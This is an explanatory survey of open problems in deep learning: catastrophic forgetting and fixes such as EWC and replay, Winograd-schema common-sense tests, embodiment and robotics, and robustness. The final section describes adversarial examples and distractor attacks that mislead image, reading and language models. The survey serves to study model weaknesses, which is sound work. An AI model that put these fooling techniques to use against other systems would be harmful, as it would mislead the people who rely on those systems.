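*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment with which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1989. They taught a network the 17 sums that add 1 to a single digit, in either order, until it got them all right. Then they taught it the corresponding sums for 2. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums had fallen to 20 percent. After five more it was 1 percent, and by the fifteenth round it was zero. People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but in experiments with word lists they forget gradually.

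Animals may be more like networks than this suggests. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They learned the 40-second interval no faster the second time, as if the 8-second training had erased the first lesson. Rats that learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly.

### Elastic weight consolidation

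Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a method called elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which restricts changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks. During training on task B, the network minimises

loss = L_B + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

L_B is the error on the new task, and wᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of task A. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value. Fᵢ measures how sharply the error on A rises when weight i moves, and it sets the stiffness of that weight's spring. λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one.

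In the example, the second input was always 0 during task A, so F₂ is 0 and w₂ can move freely. F₁ is 1 if the error is half the squared difference from the target. The spring holds w₁ at 1, and training reaches (1, −1), which solves both tasks. If both weights had equally stiff springs, with λ = 2, training would stop at (0.75, −0.25), which gives wrong answers for both tasks, 0.75 for A and 0.5 for B.

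Kirkpatrick's team tested EWC on images of handwritten digits, making each new task by scrambling the pixels of every image in the same new pattern. Earlier methods had done reasonably well on at most two such tasks. With EWC, a network learned many in sequence, and its error rate grew only modestly. The team also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, counting human-level play or better as 1 point per game. Without EWC, the agent never learned more than one game and its total stayed below 1, whereas with EWC it learned several. But the agent also had a few weights reserved for each game and a store of recent play, so the result was not due to EWC alone.

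A year before GPT-3, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) showed in *Three scenarios for continual learning* that EWC had not solved forgetting, because it failed when a network had to infer which task it was facing. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) published a fuller comparison in *Three types of incremental learning*, in which networks learned the ten digits two at a time.

| Training method | Told which pair the digit is from | Must choose among all ten digits |
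|---|---|---|
| One pair after another, no protection | 84.3% | 19.9% |
| EWC | 99.1% | 20.6% |
| A separate small network for each pair | 99.6% | – |
| Replay of 100 stored images per digit | 99.0% | 88.8% |
| All ten digits together | 99.7% | 98.2% |

A network that recognises only the last pair of digits it learned will score about 20 percent in the right-hand column, and EWC did hardly any better. The likely reason is that EWC only preserves what the network has already learned, and a network that learned to tell 0 from 1 and 2 from 3 was never trained to tell 1 from 2.

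### Replay and extra parameters

Replay mixes old examples into the new training, which lets the network compare a 1 with a 2. It was the only approach that ranked among the best in all of van de Ven's tests. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had thought it impractical for large numbers of tasks because the store of old examples would grow with each one. But storing 100 of the roughly 6,000 training images for each digit gave most of the benefit. On a harder test with 100 categories of photograph, replay scored 38 percent, compared with 50 percent for training on everything at once and 8 percent for EWC.

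The alternative is to give each task its own parameters, as in the table's third row. Learning a new task then can't overwrite an old one, but something has to choose the right network for each input, and a network for one task gains nothing from what another has learned. Even so, when the task was known, most of the more elaborate methods did worse than separate small networks. Preventing forgetting is therefore fairly easy when the task is known. Using old knowledge to help with new tasks, as people do all the time, is harder.

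### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose its plasticity, its ability to learn anything new. This is a different problem from forgetting, and replay doesn't address it directly. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, demonstrated the problem. Sutton, a co-author, objects to language models partly because they do not learn from their own experience.

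Researchers divided ImageNet's categories into pairs and trained networks on thousands of small tasks in sequence, such as telling cats from houses. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, and the tasks did not get harder. The networks reached up to 88 percent accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

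In a second experiment, a network learned 100 image categories, five at a time, and kept training on the old ones so that forgetting would not affect the result. Its earlier training helped at first, but by the end it was 5 percent less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. In a third, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every two million steps, and it adapted worse and worse. Even with constant friction, a standard reinforcement learning method improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million the robot failed every time.

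Many of the networks' neurons had stopped responding to almost any input or had become too similar to one another. Dohare and colleagues therefore developed continual backpropagation, which keeps a running score of each neuron's usefulness:

u = 0.99 × (previous u) + 0.01 × |h| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

Here h is the neuron's output. The method periodically gives the lowest-scoring neuron new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the change does not disturb what the network already does. In the experiment with 100 categories, replacing about one neuron in the last layer every 200 updates eliminated the loss of plasticity.

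Dohare and colleagues concluded that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting learning needs a random component, but their own results are less clear-cut. On the ImageNet tasks, a standard, non-random penalty on large weights kept networks improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The penalty doesn't always work, though, since the network that lost 5 percent on the 100 categories already had one. The team did not test language models, because a single training run would have cost millions of dollars, so it is unclear how much of this applies to them. In a simpler experiment, networks with more neurons lost less plasticity, but even the largest lost some.

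### What scale changed

Scale has done more to reduce forgetting than EWC or replay. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) trained image networks on about 14 million labelled pictures, then taught each network to recognise five kinds of object, such as cats and aeroplanes, followed by five others. A network with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5 percentage points of accuracy on the first five, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a point. In earlier work on the same kind of test, an 18-layer network lost nearly 40 points with no protection against forgetting, 20 with EWC and 5 with replay.

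Larger networks forgot less only if they had been pretrained. Those that started from random weights forgot roughly as much as small ones. Ramasesh and colleagues also found that large pretrained networks' representations of different kinds of object overlapped less. In the two-weight example, if the inputs for task B had been (0, 1), training on B would not have changed w₁.

This was an old idea. French had argued in the early 1990s that overlap was the main cause of forgetting. His review cites a finding that a network first trained on random samples from a highly structured domain could later learn more from that domain without catastrophic interference. Pretraining on a large, varied collection does something similar for a much broader domain. But most of Ramasesh's tests gave each task its own output layer, which made them easier than the ten-digit test that EWC had failed.

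The evidence on language models is mixed. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models before and after further training with methods that developers use in practice. The study counted the questions that a model answered correctly before this training and incorrectly afterwards, because learning the name of one US president does not make up for forgetting another. After correcting for lucky guesses, it generally found low to moderate forgetting, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models usually forgot less. Some of the apparent forgetting may be a change in how a model answers. For instance, a model retrained on computer code might answer a question about a president and then add some code.

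Other studies found that larger models forget more. In tests by Yun Luo and colleagues, forgetting grew worse as models grew from about one billion to seven billion parameters, and *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes forgetting as more severe in large language models. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025) reports that a model's reasoning and reading comprehension got worse over a series of fine-tuning tasks. The disagreement probably comes partly from the tests, because academic studies often train a model on one narrow task after another, which developers of commercial models have good reason to avoid.

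Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, offer a more general explanation. A language model can store only about two to four bits per parameter, so a model that is nearly full has to overwrite some of what it has stored to learn more. They found that a tiny model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, mostly in English, could not improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, while a similar model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could. Larger models forget less because they have more room, but developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, which leaves little room for anything new.

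Replay works very well when a model has enough capacity, and a language model can generate the examples of old tasks itself. Marek and colleagues taught a small transformer to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them and do a second kind of addition. With ordinary training, learning each new skill destroyed the earlier ones, much as in McCloskey and Cohen's experiment. When the team mixed in examples generated by a copy of the model saved before each new task, the model forgot nothing. Generating the examples largely resolves Kirkpatrick's objection about storage. The method also nearly eliminated forgetting when the team taught a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to write Verilog, a language for designing chips.

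Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting that occurs when a model trains on new data to the weights that produce the scores of tokens that are rare in that data. Next-token training lowers the score of every token that does not come next, so training on Korean text repeatedly lowers the scores of English words by small amounts. Marcus's network learned to always write 0 as the last digit in a similar way. A one-line change to the training algorithm removed between 39 and 68 percent of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion parameters, and combining it with replay removed about 80 percent in one test.

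### Fixed weights in late 2026

Leading language models still appear to have fixed weights between releases. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares them to patients with a form of amnesia who keep their old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. A model can use information in its context but loses that information once it leaves the context, unless the model has saved it in notes or elsewhere.

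Some developers now update their models more often. In September 2025 the company Cursor described updating its code-completion model several times a day, using records of which suggestions programmers accepted. This is close to continual learning for one narrow skill, though every user gets the same new weights. 极客公园's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026) reports that the Chinese startup Mind Lab entered the field in September 2026, aiming to make training a model as simple as using one.

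Google's *Nested Learning* proposes changing the design of the network. In an ordinary transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the weights never change after training. Behrouz's team designed a network called Hope, which adds layers of memory that update at different rates between these extremes. The faster layers adapt quickly but soon forget. The slower ones keep information for longer, so a faster layer can partly recover what it has forgotten from them.

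In one test, a model had to learn Kalamang and then Manchu, an endangered language of northeast China, from material supplied after training. An ordinary model learned each language reasonably well separately. When it learned one after the other, its translations were little better than they would have been without the material. Hope with three extra layers of memory learned the two in sequence almost as well as the ordinary model learned each separately. Versions of Llama converted to this design also beat EWC and ordinary in-context learning at sorting text into a growing number of categories.

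These results are promising, but the tests were short compared with months of use, and Google's own team ran them. When the team trained models from scratch, ordinary transformers still did better than Hope at recalling details from a text. Behrouz and colleagues say Hope has not "solved" catastrophic forgetting in general. They think any network with limited capacity has to forget some things to make room for others, which fits Marek's results.

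### Is retraining enough?

The limit arguably matters less than researchers expected in 2016. Developers can mix old and new data and train a model on everything together, so they do not have to teach it tasks in sequence. Retraining is expensive, but one retraining serves millions of users, whereas each person has to learn separately. Retraining has also become frequent, judging by the three OpenAI models that were tested on ARC-AGI-3 between July and December 2026. Between releases, in-context learning, retrieval and notes can supply recent facts. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis also suggests that a model can do original work without changing its weights, at least when it can write down its progress.

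The opposing argument is that much of what people learn on the job is hard to write down. In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the example of teaching the saxophone by having each student make one attempt, then leave and pass written notes to the next, who has never touched the instrument. Nobody would learn to play, however good the notes were. A model that starts each task from the same weights is in a similar position. Retraining can help if many users need the same skill, but it is a poor way to learn one company's habits or how a particular robot's joints have worn, and the data may be private.

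Both arguments are partly right. Models have become much more capable with fixed weights, so the lack of continual learning was not a barrier to progress in general. But fixed weights are still a handicap in work where skill comes from long practice in one place. Replay takes little extra compute, so it may be practical to fine-tune a separate copy of a model for each such job without a new design. Researchers could test whether this is worthwhile by comparing a copy trained on a year of one job with an unchanged copy that has only the year's notes.

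## Common sense and the need for a body

Researchers use "common sense" to mean everyday knowledge about objects, people, space and time, and the ordinary conclusions people draw from it. People rarely write this knowledge down, because everyone already knows, for example, that a full cup spills when it tips. *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) illustrates it with three questions: whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, whether someone could make a salad from a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin.

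Davis and Marcus thought that language programs avoided the need for common sense by relying on words that often occur close together. Google Translate gave the right German for "working" in "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working". But it translated "The electrician who came to fix the telephone is working" to mean that the electrician was functioning properly. Robots would need common sense too. A robot waiter should not pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach in it, and a cleaning robot should not put the cat away on a shelf.

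Researchers disagreed about whether a machine could learn such things by reading, or whether it had to see, act or have a body.

### A test made of pronouns

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the best-known test of common sense in 2010. It uses Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In Terry Winograd's original example from 1972, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. The first "they" means the councilmen and the second means the demonstrators. LeCun's sentence about the trophy and the suitcase is another schema, taken from Levesque.

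The design rules out many shortcuts. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A rule such as "pick the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is wrong for one of them and scores 50 percent on average. Levesque also excluded pairs that word associations could settle. For example, a pair about a racing car and a school bus would be excluded if the changed word was "fast", because "fast" often appears near "racing car". The remaining pairs seemed to require knowing, for example, that fear of violence is a reason to refuse a permit. Davis and Marcus wrote of the councilmen example that "no purely linguistic clue suffices".

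The only Winograd Schema contest, held in 2016, offered $25,000 for a program that scored at least 90 percent in each of two rounds. The first round consisted of 60 ordinary pronoun problems, mostly from books, and the second would have used true schemas. People scored above 90 percent, but Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that the six programs scored between 32 and 58 percent and none reached the second round.

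Within four years, language models had nearly solved the schemas. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) collects the results on a standard set of 273 sentences.

| System | Year | Extra training on pronoun problems | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and web searches | 2018 | No | 57.1% |
| Recurrent language models | 2018 | No | 63.7% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | No | 70.7% |
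| BERT | 2019 | Yes | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa (BERT's design, trained on ten times as much text) | 2019 | Yes | 90.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | No | 88.3% |

People scored 92 percent on about half of these sentences. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is the most informative because it came almost entirely from scale. Brown and colleagues found 132 of the schemas in GPT-3's training text, but leaving out the overlapping ones lowered its score by only 2.6 percent.

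### Common sense or a flawed test?

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had expected something like this. In February 2011 he warned Davis by email that a contest would attract clever engineers, who would find brute-force tricks for one narrow problem without making progress on understanding.

The schemas did contain some shortcuts. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be repaired or removed. People talk about repairing roofs far more than repairing trees. Other researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273. A program that got all 37 right by association and guessed the rest would score about 57 percent, so obvious associations can't explain scores near 90 percent.

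Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, looked for subtler shortcuts. They paid online workers to write tens of thousands of new problems, then filtered them as follows:

1. Use RoBERTa to turn each problem into a list of numbers.
2. Train 64 very simple classifiers to pick the answer from these numbers, each on a random sample of 10,000 problems.
3. Find the problems that at least three quarters of the classifiers got right without having trained on them.
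4. Remove up to 500 of these, and repeat until few are left to remove.

The filter removed, for example, a problem about a monkey that loved balls and ignored blocks because it found "them" exciting. A model could work out that "them" meant the balls just by matching "exciting" with "loved", since both are pleasant words. The best model scored 79.1 percent on the 12,282 problems that remained, compared with 94 percent for people.

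That gap soon narrowed as well. By 2021 a model with extra training on such problems had reached 91.3 percent. Among models without that training, larger ones scored higher. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists scores of 69.2 percent for the smallest version of Llama 2 and 80.2 percent for the largest, which had ten times as many parameters. GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent with a few examples in its prompt.

WinoGrande also had faults. Kocijan and colleagues found that one problem, about square tablecloths, included its own answer, and that more than half of the filtered problems lacked a partner sentence. Without the partner, a crude rule is not guaranteed to fail half the time.

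Kocijan's co-authors included Davis, Marcus and Leora Morgenstern, who had all helped to develop the challenge. They concluded that machines had beaten it without acquiring common sense. They thought they had been wrong to assume that a machine must interpret pronouns the way people do. The schemas also covered only a small part of common sense, with almost nothing about what one person believes about another's beliefs. Models that chose the right answer often could not identify the right explanation for it.

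This was a candid admission, but the evidence that models relied on shortcuts is weaker than the verdict suggests. Much of it came from models given extra training on pronoun problems, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledged that one of the main critical studies tested only such models. They also wrote that AI was more likely to fail when discussing a pot knocked off a counter than when discussing machine consciousness. Chatbots now discuss such accidents well. They also easily answer the question about the carrot, though it has been online since 2015 and may have been in their training data.

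Text therefore contained enough clues to solve the schemas, contrary to what Davis and Marcus had written, but learning to solve them took far more words than a child ever hears.

### The octopus argument

Some researchers made a stronger claim, that no amount of text could teach a machine what words mean. The best-known version is by two linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, who wrote it before GPT-3 and published it about six weeks after. It runs as follows:

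1. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, namely what a speaker wants to convey.
2. A model that learns only by predicting text receives the words and nothing else.
3. The words alone don't contain enough information to recover the relation.
4. So the model can't learn meaning, however much text it has.

Bender and Koller illustrated their argument with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict one speaker's replies to the other. One day it cuts the cable and replies in that person's place. Small talk goes well. When the other speaker describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make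 a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are. GPT-2 answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

The argument combines a definition of meaning with a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. The bear example is no longer such a test, since current chatbots give sensible advice about it. They also proposed a stricter test, in which a model trains on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, with no record of what the programs do when they run. They thought it would be absurd to expect the model to work out a program's output. In 2024 Alex Gu and colleagues tried something similar with 800 short Python functions. GPT-4 gave the right output for 81 percent of them when it wrote out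 its reasoning.

Defenders can reply that GPT-4 saw more than programs alone. Code on GitHub often comes with tests that specify what a program should return for a given input, and Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could get some meaning from these. They added that its developers would have to equip it to recognise the tests, but this seems to have been unnecessary. But if tests can supply meaning, ordinary English should too, because it is full of requests followed by descriptions of what people did in response. The second premise then fails for real text, much as Pearl's assumption that machines would learn only from observations did.

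There is also evidence against the third premise. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed language models what "left" meant by marking positions in a small grid of text characters, then tested related words such as "right". Smaller models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 could apply several words that were not in the examples. It had apparently learned from text how the directions relate to one another, so a few examples were enough to connect them to the grid.

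Part of the argument is hard to test. Bender and Koller conceded that very good translation by systems trained only on separate texts in each language would seem to contradict them, but they suggested that it might instead show that translation doesn't require understanding. Any success could be explained the same way, so this part of the argument is a dispute about the word "meaning" and doesn't predict what language models can do.

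### Images, action and a body

In April 2020, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues argued for a similar conclusion in *Experience Grounds Language*. They listed five sources of experience in ascending order: small collections of text, the internet, perception, a body, and social life. They wrote that "you can't learn language from the radio" and thought that research, most of which they placed at the second level, had to move to the higher ones.

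They were probably right about children. Bender and Koller cite an experiment in which babies from English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds after short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not after Mandarin television or radio. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes supporting studies of adults, in which sentences about tools such as hammers activated brain areas involved in using them. But this evidence is about how people learn and understand language, and inferring that machines must do it the same way repeats the mistake that Kocijan and colleagues found in their own test.

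Images, action and a physical body are separate needs, and a machine can have one without the others.

A model needs images to answer questions about them, such as how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. Camilleri and Prescott (2017), in *Analysing the Limitations of Deep Learning for Developmental Robotics*, complained that deep learning systems could not combine several senses and so could not connect what they learned through one to another. Developers have since removed that weakness by extending text prediction models to take in pictures and sound. Sight seems to matter much less for language itself, since children born blind also learn to talk.

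A program can act without a body. A programming agent, for example, runs its code, reads the error message and tries again. Since 1991, Brooks has distinguished between being situated, which means responding to the world as it is now, and being embodied, which means having a body that feels the results of its own movements. He gives the example of a talking robot face that responds to a person's words and expressions, which is situated but hardly embodied. A programming agent is arguably situated too, although its surroundings are files.

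The case for a physical body is the weakest of the three for language. Many children with severe spinal muscular atrophy never crawl or walk, yet they learn to talk. This evidence isn't conclusive, because their bodies still feel, but GPT-3 had no body and could follow a definition of an invented word. Later chatbots are weaker evidence because developers also trained them on people's judgements of their answers. Bender and Koller had suggested that records of whether a conversation succeeded could supply some of the missing meaning. A machine may therefore benefit from contact with people, but it does not need a body to use language well.

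### Brooks's predictions

Brooks had a different reason for starting with bodies. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could sense their surroundings and move through them, and comparatively little time to add language and expert knowledge. He inferred that reasoning would be fairly simple once a machine could cope with the physical world, and recommended building simple but complete robots first.

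Language models reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems before any robot could find its way around an ordinary cluttered house. Brooks was right that navigation was the harder problem, but contrary to what he expected, researchers did not have to solve it first.

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions, and he has scored them every year since. The table combines the eighth annual review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), with his July update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

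| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Met in 2023 by language models |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in general use | 2025 | Too optimistic, because models lack lasting memory |
| Laboratory robot that gets around almost any US home, including steps | Not before 2026 | No demonstration yet |
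| Robot in use that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Robot in use that helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Very slow progress |

Brooks's robotics forecasts have held up well, and he says he was too optimistic about several of them. But a "not before" prediction is easy for a pessimist to get right, because it is wrong only if the robot arrives before the stated date.

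His record on deep learning is worse. He predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that its era was over. He shouldn't get credit for predicting the "next big thing" either, because language models are deep learning, as he explains in his own scorecard. He admits he had no idea in 2018 that language models would come next.

### Robots in 2026

The main way to use language models in robotics is the vision-language-action model, such as Google DeepMind's RT-2 from 2023. RT-2's developers started with a network that already answered questions about pictures, then trained it further on recordings of a robot arm. They divided each part of a movement, such as a shift to the left or a turn of the wrist, into 256 steps and wrote the step numbers as tokens. The network could then output movements in the same way as words.

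When told to pick up the extinct animal, RT-2 chose a toy dinosaur, although none of its robot recordings had taught it to do so. It succeeded in 62 percent of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor. The web data let the robot apply its existing skills to more objects and instructions, but did not teach it any new movements.

In 2018 Marcus wrote that robots generally failed to carry abstract plans over to new environments. That is less true now. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed that its model π0.5 could control wheeled robots as they tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though the robots sometimes failed and could not climb stairs.

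The robots that work reliably mostly have narrow jobs. A company Brooks co-founded has sold 55 million cleaning robots, and warehouses use robots with suction cups to pick packages out of piles. The soft cup bends to fit the object, so the robot needs much less skill. Driverless taxis can handle busy streets, but with human help. When a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars were designed to treat the dark lights as stop signs, but many requested confirmation from a remote worker. The requests piled up, and the waiting cars blocked junctions.

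According to Brooks, no robot can do what a nine-year-old could do on a delivery round, such as climbing unfamiliar steps and working the handle of a parcel box it has never seen. He describes the dancing and somersaults of humanoid robots as theatre, rehearsed for one particular floor. Walking robots are also dangerous to stand near. If an engineer doubles a robot's height and keeps its proportions, it weighs eight times as much and releases 16 times as much energy when it falls. An emergency stop button adds to the danger, because cutting the power can make the robot fall over. Lighter robots are safer but can't hold up an elderly person.

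Brooks makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he isn't neutral, but some makers of humanoids agree with him. He quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal headline, "Even the Companies Making Humanoid Robots Think They're Overhyped".

It is less clear whether more data would solve the problem. Brooks thinks developers are collecting the wrong kind. Video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses, and a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. He also expects progress to depend on better materials and on grippers built for particular jobs. But he notes that companies plan to have people control home robots remotely. If a person can do useful work through a robot's cameras and hands, the robot's body is good enough for that work and it lacks only control, which it might learn.

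Nobody has yet tested scaling in robotics the way GPT-3 tested it in language. V-JEPA 2 learned almost entirely from internet video, but no similarly large source of data exists for the forces in a hand. The failure of robots so far is therefore good evidence that physical skills are hard to learn and that data on them is expensive to collect, but weak evidence that deep learning can't acquire them.

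Whether this is an obstacle to general AI depends on the definition. The 2016 survey defined high-level machine intelligence as doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which includes physical tasks such as folding laundry and lifting patients. The experts interviewed just before GPT-3 were asked only about the mental abilities needed for useful work, and a machine could have all of those without any physical skills.

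## Reliability on altered and deceptive inputs

Robots work best in places that resemble the ones they trained in. Before GPT-3, critics had found a similar weakness in networks that recognised images, read text or played games. These networks did very well on standard tests, then failed after changes that would hardly trouble a person. Three terms describe different parts of the problem:

- **Out-of-distribution input:** an input that differs systematically from the training data. If a network has trained on photographs of cows in fields, a cow on a beach is an example.
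- **Shortcut learning:** learning a rule that works on data like the training data but isn't the intended rule. One network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.
- **Adversarial example:** an input that someone has deliberately altered to cause a mistake. For instance, pixel changes too small to see can make a network label a photograph of something else as an ostrich.

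*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes both the cow and the X-ray cases. A shortcut can go unnoticed until an out-of-distribution input exposes it. The pneumonia network, for example, did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but badly on scans from new hospitals.

### The evidence that persuaded critics

The ostrich example comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which named adversarial examples. The researchers searched automatically for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer, and found one for every image they tried. For AlexNet, the typical change to a pixel was less than 1 percent of the pixel's full range. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely different pictures. Random noise did much less harm, and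 a network still got half of a set of handwritten digits right when the researchers had added enough noise to make them barely readable to people.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such examples fool networks because networks behave largely linearly, mostly adding up the effects of their inputs. If 10,000 pixels each change slightly in whichever direction favours the wrong answer, the total effect is 10,000 times that of one pixel. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their total effect is typically only about 100 times (the square root of 10,000) that of one pixel.

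In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested sixteen reading systems on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. One system correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, but it answered "Jeff Dean" after the researchers added a sentence saying that Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. Added sentences of this kind cut the systems' average score from 75 to 36 percent. The systems often missed differences in wording that changed the meaning, whereas image networks were too sensitive to irrelevant changes.

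The fall to 36 percent slightly exaggerates the gap with people, because the researchers tried up to five added sentences and counted only the most damaging one. With one sentence chosen at random, the systems averaged about 47 percent, while people's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 percent.

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) tested A3C, a leading reinforcement learning system, on altered layouts of the video game Breakout after training it on the standard game. With the paddle a few pixels higher, A3C averaged 0.6 points, while the team's own system, which learned explicit rules about objects, averaged 41. With a wall in the middle of the screen, A3C averaged about 10 and the team's system about 35. The researchers were promoting a rival method, and they did not report A3C's score on the standard game, so how far its score fell is unknown. Still, moving the paddle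 a few pixels should not have mattered if A3C had learned how the paddle controls the ball.

The last of these tests, HANS, covered logical inference. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks judged whether one sentence implies another by checking whether the two share the same words. This rule correctly concludes that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it also wrongly concludes that "The doctor saw the lawyer" implies "The lawyer saw the doctor". BERT scored 84 percent on a standard test but zero on pairs that swapped subject and object. The four networks in the study mostly scored below 10 percent on pairs where word matching gave the wrong answer, while guessing would have scored 50 percent.

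### Would more data have helped?

Marcus cited the Breakout and reading experiments as evidence that the patterns deep learning picks up are "more superficial" than they first appear. In April 2020, a month before GPT-3, Geirhos and colleagues argued that making datasets a few orders of magnitude larger would not alone eliminate shortcuts, because large datasets have systematic biases too. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, even in a very large collection.

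They demonstrated the problem with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes, and did no better than guessing when the positions changed. Sorting by position and sorting by shape both fit the training data perfectly, as two rules had in Marcus's experiment with copying binary numbers, so the data gave the network no basis for choosing the rule its designers wanted.

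Adding examples can settle such a question only if they differ in kind from the existing ones. The standard training set for HANS contained 2,158 sentence pairs that supported the word-matching rule and only 261 that contradicted it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS, about 8 percent of the original total, most of the networks did very well. The researchers concluded that the training data was more to blame than the design of the networks.

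This kind of repair has limits. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the added training examples, BERT handled some of those types well and failed completely on others. Jia and Liang also retrained a reading system on paragraphs with added sentences, and its score on their test rose from about 35 to 70 percent. But they had always put the added sentence last, and when they moved it to the start and changed the fake answers, the score fell to about 39 percent. The system had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence.

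The larger training sets of the following years were also much more varied, which made networks much more reliable on unfamiliar kinds of images. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from captioned images on the internet, matched an older network's 76 percent accuracy on ImageNet photographs. On sketches of the same categories, CLIP scored 60 percent and the older network 25 percent. On household objects photographed at odd angles and in odd places, CLIP scored 72 percent and the older network 33 percent. In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues tested possible reasons for CLIP's advantage and found that the main one was the diversity of its training images.

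Scale also weakened one of the best-known shortcuts. Geirhos and others had found that image networks relied on texture, so they labelled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. In 2023 a team at Google that included Geirhos tested a network with 22 billion parameters on such pictures. Of its answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 87 percent matched the shape, compared with 20 to 30 percent for most earlier networks and 96 percent for people. On HANS, Chenglei Si and colleagues reported in 2022 that a version of GPT-3 with examples in its prompt scored about 75 percent, a few points below its score on ordinary inference questions.

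Geirhos and colleagues were therefore right that the sheer amount of data isn't enough, but too pessimistic about what larger collections would contain.

### Distractions and attacks on current models

Irrelevant sentences still cause errors, though fewer than they used to. In October 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems. In a problem about how many kiwis someone had picked, they mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five. Accuracy fell by almost two thirds for the worst-affected model but by less than a fifth for an early version of OpenAI's o1. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that irrelevant additions, such as a remark about how much cats sleep, roughly tripled the error rate of DeepSeek's R1, from about 1.5 to 4.5 percent. This is still a real weakness, but the effect is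 far smaller than the collapse in performance that Jia and Liang found.

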